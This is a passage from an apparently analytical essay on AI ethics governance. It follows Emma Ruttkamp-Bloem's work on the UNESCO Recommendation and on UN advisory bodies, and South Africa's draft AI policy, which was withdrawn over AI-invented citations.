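| What AI should not undermine | Safety | Safety | Safety, freedom and "autonomous decision-making" |

The experts themselves made the first change after the public consultation. They widened the value from humans to all living creatures and added the phrase "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity", which remained after the negotiations.

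The second change removed the word "harmony". This probably happened before the negotiators met, when the secretariat incorporated the states' written comments, because GPD was already objecting to the phrase "just" societies in April 2021. The rapporteur's report does not attribute the change to any state, but it records that the United Kingdom asked for the source of the paragraph on the greater whole. The report gives the source as ubuntu and cites three African scholars. The word "ubuntu" does not appear in any version of the value, so a reader of the Recommendation would need to know the philosophy already to recognise it.

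The added references to justice, freedom and autonomous decision-making suggest a concern that a government could invoke "harmony" or "consensus" to silence people who disagree with it. The additions make this harder. The concern is reasonable, and Ruttkamp-Bloem shares part of it, since she also wants cultural interpretation to stay within international law.

She considers the final wording a solid compromise but regrets that it lost a fair amount of cultural content. She is right that the meaning changed. In the older wording, harm to any one person damages the whole. In the newer wording, the whole thrives when everyone can thrive, but it is unclear what follows when a few people cannot. Suppose a city's software for detecting benefit fraud saves a lot of money but wrongly accuses 50 families. Under the older wording, the harm to those families makes the whole city worse off, but under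 the newer wording, an official could argue that the city is thriving overall.

The practical loss is smaller than this comparison suggests. The first value in the approved text still protects the 50 families, since under it no human being or community should be "harmed or subordinated" at any stage of an AI system's life. The reference to "care for others" is also arguably closer to the duties described by Gyekye and Molefe than "consensus" was. Ruttkamp-Bloem still connects the final wording with ubuntu. In her slides for a 2023 workshop, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2023), she repeats the sentence about thriving and concludes that "every human should be allowed to thrive". The text mainly lost the recognisable vocabulary of the traditions. This matters to her because she thinks people are more likely to follow rules that they recognise as partly theirs.

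### Whether ethics can lead the law

A change to the preamble more directly affected Ruttkamp-Bloem's idea that ethics can warn of a harm before the law addresses it. In May 2020 the experts wrote that ethical values "can powerfully shape" policies and legal norms by giving guidance where norms are unclear or do not yet exist, and they kept nearly the same wording in September.

Some states worried that this would allow ethics to replace human rights law, or imply that human rights were no longer fit for purpose. Many others disagreed. According to the rapporteur's report, the chair of the expert group's bureau, the post Ruttkamp-Bloem held, explained the paragraph and assured the states that nobody intended to replace the law and that ethical reflection could help people understand the issues. The states still insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law at the top. In the approved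 text, ethical values "can help develop and implement" rights-based policies and legal norms, and the reference to gaps in the law is gone.

Human rights campaigners had asked for a change of this kind. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (April 2021), GPD argued that human rights law already covers most of the harm from AI, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that a separate set of undefined ethical values would give governments an excuse to evade their obligations. This argument is strong for harms that the law already recognises but weaker for new ones, such as a companion chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it, where it is not obvious which right the company has violated. The approved text still allows for ethical guidance because technology moves quickly, so Ruttkamp-Bloem's idea survived in a weaker form.

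Other states asked for changes that would have weakened human rights. Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights from a paragraph on cultural diversity, and Russia also wanted to remove the words "local customs and religious traditions". The remaining states considered the paragraph a delicate compromise and kept it. But they gave way on some rights. The experts had written in September that people "have the right to be aware" when a decision is based on an algorithm. Some governments did not want to create rights beyond those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the final text says that people "should be fully informed".

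### The two assessment tools

UNESCO promised in the Recommendation to develop two tools for putting it into practice. The readiness assessment examines whether a country's laws and policies are adequate and whether its public servants and institutions have the necessary technical skills, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. This is close to what Ruttkamp-Bloem means by AI ethics capital, although the assessment also covers infrastructure and the economy. The ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system, such as software that a ministry wants to buy. Officials identify its benefits and its risks to human rights, workers and the environment, and decide how to prevent or monitor the harm.

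Russia objected to both tools during the negotiations. It wanted UNESCO to offer them only on request and argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Most states disagreed, but they had already limited UNESCO's help to "interested Member States". UNESCO says it launched both tools in Prague in December 2022.

An undated article by Indice Latam reports that about 50 countries, including 14 in Latin America, are working with the readiness assessment, and that Chile was the first to finish. That count is probably out of date. Bangladesh's report appeared in November 2025, and CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) reports that India launched its own in February 2026. It is unclear whether South Africa has completed an assessment, and there is no comparable count for the ethical impact assessment.

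A readiness report can identify specific gaps. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), for example, found that the country had no finalised national AI strategy and that its institutions were somewhat fragmented. But the government still has to find the money and staff to act on these findings.

### Criticisms and replies

The Recommendation's obvious weakness is that nobody can enforce it. Russia had the words "on a voluntary basis" added, although several states thought this was already clear. GPD replied in April 2021 that the text could still influence national policy, because governments look to non-binding standards when there is no global treaty. Governments are also generally due to report to UNESCO every four years, which may put some pressure on them.

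The lack of legal force probably also made the text more ambitious. When Russia and Iran wanted to make open data subject to domestic law, a large majority refused, partly because a voluntary text could not override anyone's laws. Negotiators used the same reasoning to keep strong language on the role of business. They might have fought much harder over the clause on mass surveillance if it had been binding.

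The unanimous vote is less impressive because the drafters did not define "social scoring" or "mass surveillance", so any government can claim that its own programme is something else. China approved the Recommendation even though it runs one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. The best reply to this objection is that a government's critics can now quote a standard that the government approved. This helps most in countries with independent courts and a free press, and least where surveillance is most oppressive.

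GPD also criticised the breadth of the text. The April 2021 draft contained about 100 detailed recommendations to governments with no order of priority, so advice on human oversight sat beside advice on digital training for artists. The text was broad partly because UNESCO's mandate covers education, science and culture as well as human rights. Governments can also consider their own circumstances and priorities, and a readiness assessment can help them choose among the recommendations. This reasonably answers the criticism for a country with a capable civil service, but a small ministry would probably have been better off with ten recommendations in order of importance.

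In August 2021, in a second commentary under the same title, GPD welcomed the stronger references to human rights but still objected to undefined terms, including "quality of life" and "just" societies. The drafters left "quality of life" open so that individuals and groups could define it for themselves within the limits of human rights. That is the role Ruttkamp-Bloem gives to culture. "Just" is harder to defend, because it replaced "harmony" and is no more precise.

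### The United States and UNESCO

The United States did not vote on the Recommendation because it was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, but the Trump administration announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. In September 2026 a Chinese news report, 环球网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), still listed UNESCO among the bodies that the United States had said it would leave. The United States, whose companies develop many of the most widely used AI systems, will soon have no part in UNESCO's reviews of the Recommendation. Other member states can still apply the Recommendation's standards to American products through their own laws.

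## Advising the UN and South Africa, 2023 to 2026

Ruttkamp-Bloem's next international appointment was to the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the body on 26 October 2023 for 12 months and asked it to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Unlike UNESCO's expert group, the body published advice in its own name, so its members could write more freely, but no government had to act on that advice.

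### The UN advisory body and its reports

The UN chose 39 members from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. They included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and He Ruimin, Singapore's chief AI officer, as well as academics such as Ruttkamp-Bloem. All served in a personal capacity, as COMEST's members do.

They had to work quickly. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*, their advice was to feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024. The members finished their interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), in less than two months. In it they set out five principles for international institutions that govern AI:

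- Governance should include everyone and benefit everyone.
- It should serve the public interest.
- It should develop together with rules for data.
- It should be universal and involve companies and civil society as well as states.
- It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other commitments that states have already made.

The members of the UN AI Advisory Body then consulted more than 2,000 people and held 18 expert sessions. They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They argued that none of the hundreds of existing AI guidelines was truly global. As evidence, they examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none, including 48 of Africa's 54 states.

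The choice of initiatives slightly exaggerates the contrast. One of the seven was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have joined them all. But removing that statement would not change the figure for Africa.

The final report has seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel would publish an annual report on what AI can do, its opportunities and its risks.
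2. A policy dialogue, held twice a year, would let governments and others compare their approaches and share information about serious AI incidents.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and identify where new ones are needed.
4. A capacity development network would link training centres and offer expertise, computing power and data to officials and researchers.
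5. A global fund would help countries that cannot afford computing power, data or training.
6. A global data framework would set common standards for the origin and use of the data that developers train AI systems on.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support and coordinate the other six.

None of these would create binding rules. Before the final report came out, Carme Artigas, co-chair of the UN advisory body, told an audience that "whatever we do must be binding", TIME reported. She feared that governments would otherwise ignore it. The members considered stronger institutions with powers to monitor and enforce, but thought that practical obstacles made a light network more realistic for now. They added that this could change if the risks became more acute. Their caution probably made the recommendations easier for governments to accept, but it also exposed them to the objection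 Ruttkamp-Bloem made to AI guidelines in 2020, that they change little in practice.

### What is known of Ruttkamp-Bloem's part

Little is publicly known about what she did as a member. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists her name and university, which establishes only her membership. The final report has "many authors". The members call it a "majority consensus" and state that nobody has to endorse every point, so none of its seven recommendations can safely be attributed to her.

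Some passages resemble her work. The members complain that accountability for AI is often absent and that "practice belies rhetoric". They also argue that every society, even one that buys all its AI systems from abroad, needs a basic "socio-technical capacity" to judge what AI can do and where it fails. This is close to her idea of AI ethics capital.

But other members had similar concerns. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese lecturer and fellow member, warned in an interview for UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024) that foreign companies could colonise the continent again if they kept using African data without involving local people. The attention to Africa in the final report could therefore have come from him, from her or from several people.

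### From recommendations to institutions

Two of the recommendations clearly became institutions. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Scientific Panel "the direct product" of the UN advisory body's recommendation. That is largely right, although governments had also called for both institutions in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month the final report appeared. The Compact's negotiators must therefore have relied mostly on earlier drafts and discussions.

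More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Scientific Panel. Guterres recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint them. The Assembly often makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Scientific Panel but objected to a Russian nominee who, it said, had close links to Russian state institutions.

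The American representative called the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay's representative replied for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. She recalled the bloc's demand for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair role in governing AI, and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

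The American worry about regulation is hard to reconcile with the Scientific Panel's mandate. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel reviews existing research and cannot set rules or prescribe policy. The complaint about the UN's own mandate deserves more attention, since the UN has limited money and many other tasks. But the American representative named human rights among the UN's core missions, and AI clearly affects them, for example through surveillance. Uruguay replied that many countries have no other way to take part in discussions of AI. That is a reason to want the panel, but it does not really address the complaint about the UN's mandate.

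In some ways governments created less than the UN advisory body had asked for:

| | What the UN advisory body recommended | What governments created |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel's reports | An annual report, quarterly research digests, and extra reports on new risks | An annual report, with shorter briefs if the members think them necessary |
| Policy dialogue's meetings | Twice a year | One session in 2026 and another planned for 2027 |
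| Policy dialogue's purpose | Sharing good practice, and information about serious incidents | Sharing practice and making national approaches compatible |

The Scientific Panel is fairly independent. Its members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no UN official reviews or approves their findings, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. In March 2026 the members elected two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel's first annual report was due at the opening session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Global Dialogue cannot enforce anything either, so the report's effect depends on whether governments use it at home.

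The proposed AI office exists only in a looser form. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The same three bodies and the Secretary-General's office support the Global Dialogue, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026). This arrangement provides much of the coordination the UN advisory body intended, but the office at its centre deals with digital technology in general.

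It is less clear what has become of the standards exchange, the capacity network, the global fund and the data framework. The August 2025 resolution did not create them, but member states could return to them when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The fund and the network would probably matter most to many African countries. According to the final report, none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. Governments can learn about that problem from a scientific report, but they would still need money to build data centres.

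Vukosi Marivate, the first head of the University of Pretoria's AfriDSAI, is the Scientific Panel's South African member. The South African government congratulated him when Guterres recommended him (SAnews, *Government congratulates Prof Marivate*, 2026). He serves until February 2029.

### Military AI and other advisory work

The Scientific Panel's mandate excludes military AI, but Ruttkamp-Bloem has advised on that subject elsewhere. The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023, with the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a research institute, as its secretariat. HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* lists her as the only expert adviser from Africa, along with three African commissioners. In its final report, GC REAIM (2025) thanked the advisers for supporting the discussions, but she was not one of the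 commissioners responsible for the text.

According to her HCSS profile, her work also includes AI ethics projects with the African Union's development agency and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. She has sat on advisory boards for the German software company SAP and for WASP-HS, a Swedish research programme on AI and society. She also contributed to UNESCO's tools for putting the Recommendation into practice.

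### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the communications department published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April, with two months for public comment. The draft proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and a National AI Safety Institute. It also included a principle of fairness between generations. Ruttkamp-Bloem has argued for the same principle, but it is common in public policy, so its inclusion is not evidence that she worked on the draft.

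Some critics objected to the draft's content. Stafford Masie, a technology investor, thought the government was putting governance ahead of infrastructure and risked "regulating away" South Africa's place in the AI economy. The news site News24 soon found that the draft also cited articles that did not exist.

TechCentral (2026) reported that at least six of the 67 references were fictitious. Some cited journals that do not exist, and others cited articles that real journals had never published. The editors of three journals, including the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, confirmed this to News24. Someone had used generative AI to compile references without disclosing it. A language model can invent a citation because it produces text that resembles real citations, whether or not the article exists.

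The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and a notice in the Gazette of 12 June made it official, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

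Malatsi told MPs that the department's internal checks had missed the problem, and the department suspended two officials while it investigated. Khusela Diko, who chairs parliament's communications committee, accused him of looking for a "scape-bot", a machine to blame for a human failure. The case did not involve a responsibility gap of the kind Tollon studies, because anyone who compiled, reviewed or approved the reference list could have looked up the articles.

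Ruttkamp-Bloem's idea of AI ethics capital explains the failure better. The department was writing a policy on the responsible use of AI, but the people involved evidently lacked the habit of checking an AI tool's output. Malatsi promised to enforce an internal policy on responsible AI use, but if Ruttkamp-Bloem's 2020 argument is right, it will achieve little unless the staff also develop that habit.

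In May Malatsi appointed a panel of seven independent experts to help rebuild the policy. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits), chairs the panel, and Marivate is a member. The others come mainly from law, AI research and digital governance. Ruttkamp-Bloem is not on the panel. In Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel*, Rosman said the policy had to protect people from harm, encourage innovation and build the country's abilities. His main fear is that South Africans will only consume AI systems that other societies have built for their own needs.

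The experts' tasks include recommending changes and replacing the flawed citations, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). Replacing citations is risky if it means looking for sources to support conclusions the drafters had already reached. A sounder method would be to check each claim against the evidence and drop those that are unsupported. The experts can recommend removals, which at least allows them to work this way.

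### The Academy of Science's criticisms

Ruttkamp-Bloem's documented role in the South African debate is at the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf), which has a legal mandate to give science-based policy advice. In May 2026 she and Tommie Meyer, who helped found CAIR, were among the 14 members of the steering committee for ASSAf's forum on AI. Julian May, who works on economic development, chaired the committee, and the other members' fields ranged from law to virology.

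Malatsi had told MPs that much of the draft's content had not been significantly challenged. After the draft appeared, the steering committee criticised more than the references, calling for clearer concepts, more coherent analysis and better use of evidence, according to ASSAf. It wanted innovation balanced with safeguards for human rights, equity and data, and it thought responsibility for AI was too fragmented across institutions.

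The committee later set out eight priorities for a new policy, most of them about how the government writes policy. It said officials should disclose when they use AI, verify what it produces, and record their sources and methods. Independent experts should examine the results, and someone should be clearly accountable for decisions that rely on AI. The committee also asked the government to be open about the uncertainties and risks of AI systems, to coordinate its institutions better, and to teach people in schools, universities and government to use AI critically.

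Under the heading of epistemic justice, the committee warned that AI systems may reproduce existing inequalities in whose knowledge counts. It recommended support for African languages, local datasets and research from the Global South. Ruttkamp-Bloem is familiar with these issues, but the priorities are the whole committee's, and its published statement does not identify who proposed them.

The advice on process is sound, and following it would very likely have exposed the false references before publication. The list gives less guidance on the harder political choices, such as whether South Africa needs seven new institutions or could give the work to existing regulators.

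### The missed November target

In May 2026 the department planned to submit the revised policy to Cabinet by November and invite public comment in January 2027, but the policy did not reach Cabinet by then. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that by September Malatsi was promising it would reach Cabinet by the end of the financial year, in March 2027. At the end of October the policy team was still working to finish its own part by 30 November, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). The public will not see the text until Cabinet has approved it for comment.

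Some delay is reasonable after such an embarrassing mistake, but the secrecy is harder to defend. In late November the officials rewriting the policy told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). This is a poor start for a policy meant to restore trust, and it falls short of the openness the Academy had called for.

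The same parliamentary committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Unlike a policy, which sets out the government's intentions for its departments, an Act could give people rights they can enforce in court. Until a policy or an Act is in place, South Africans harmed by an AI system must rely on existing laws, such as the data protection law.
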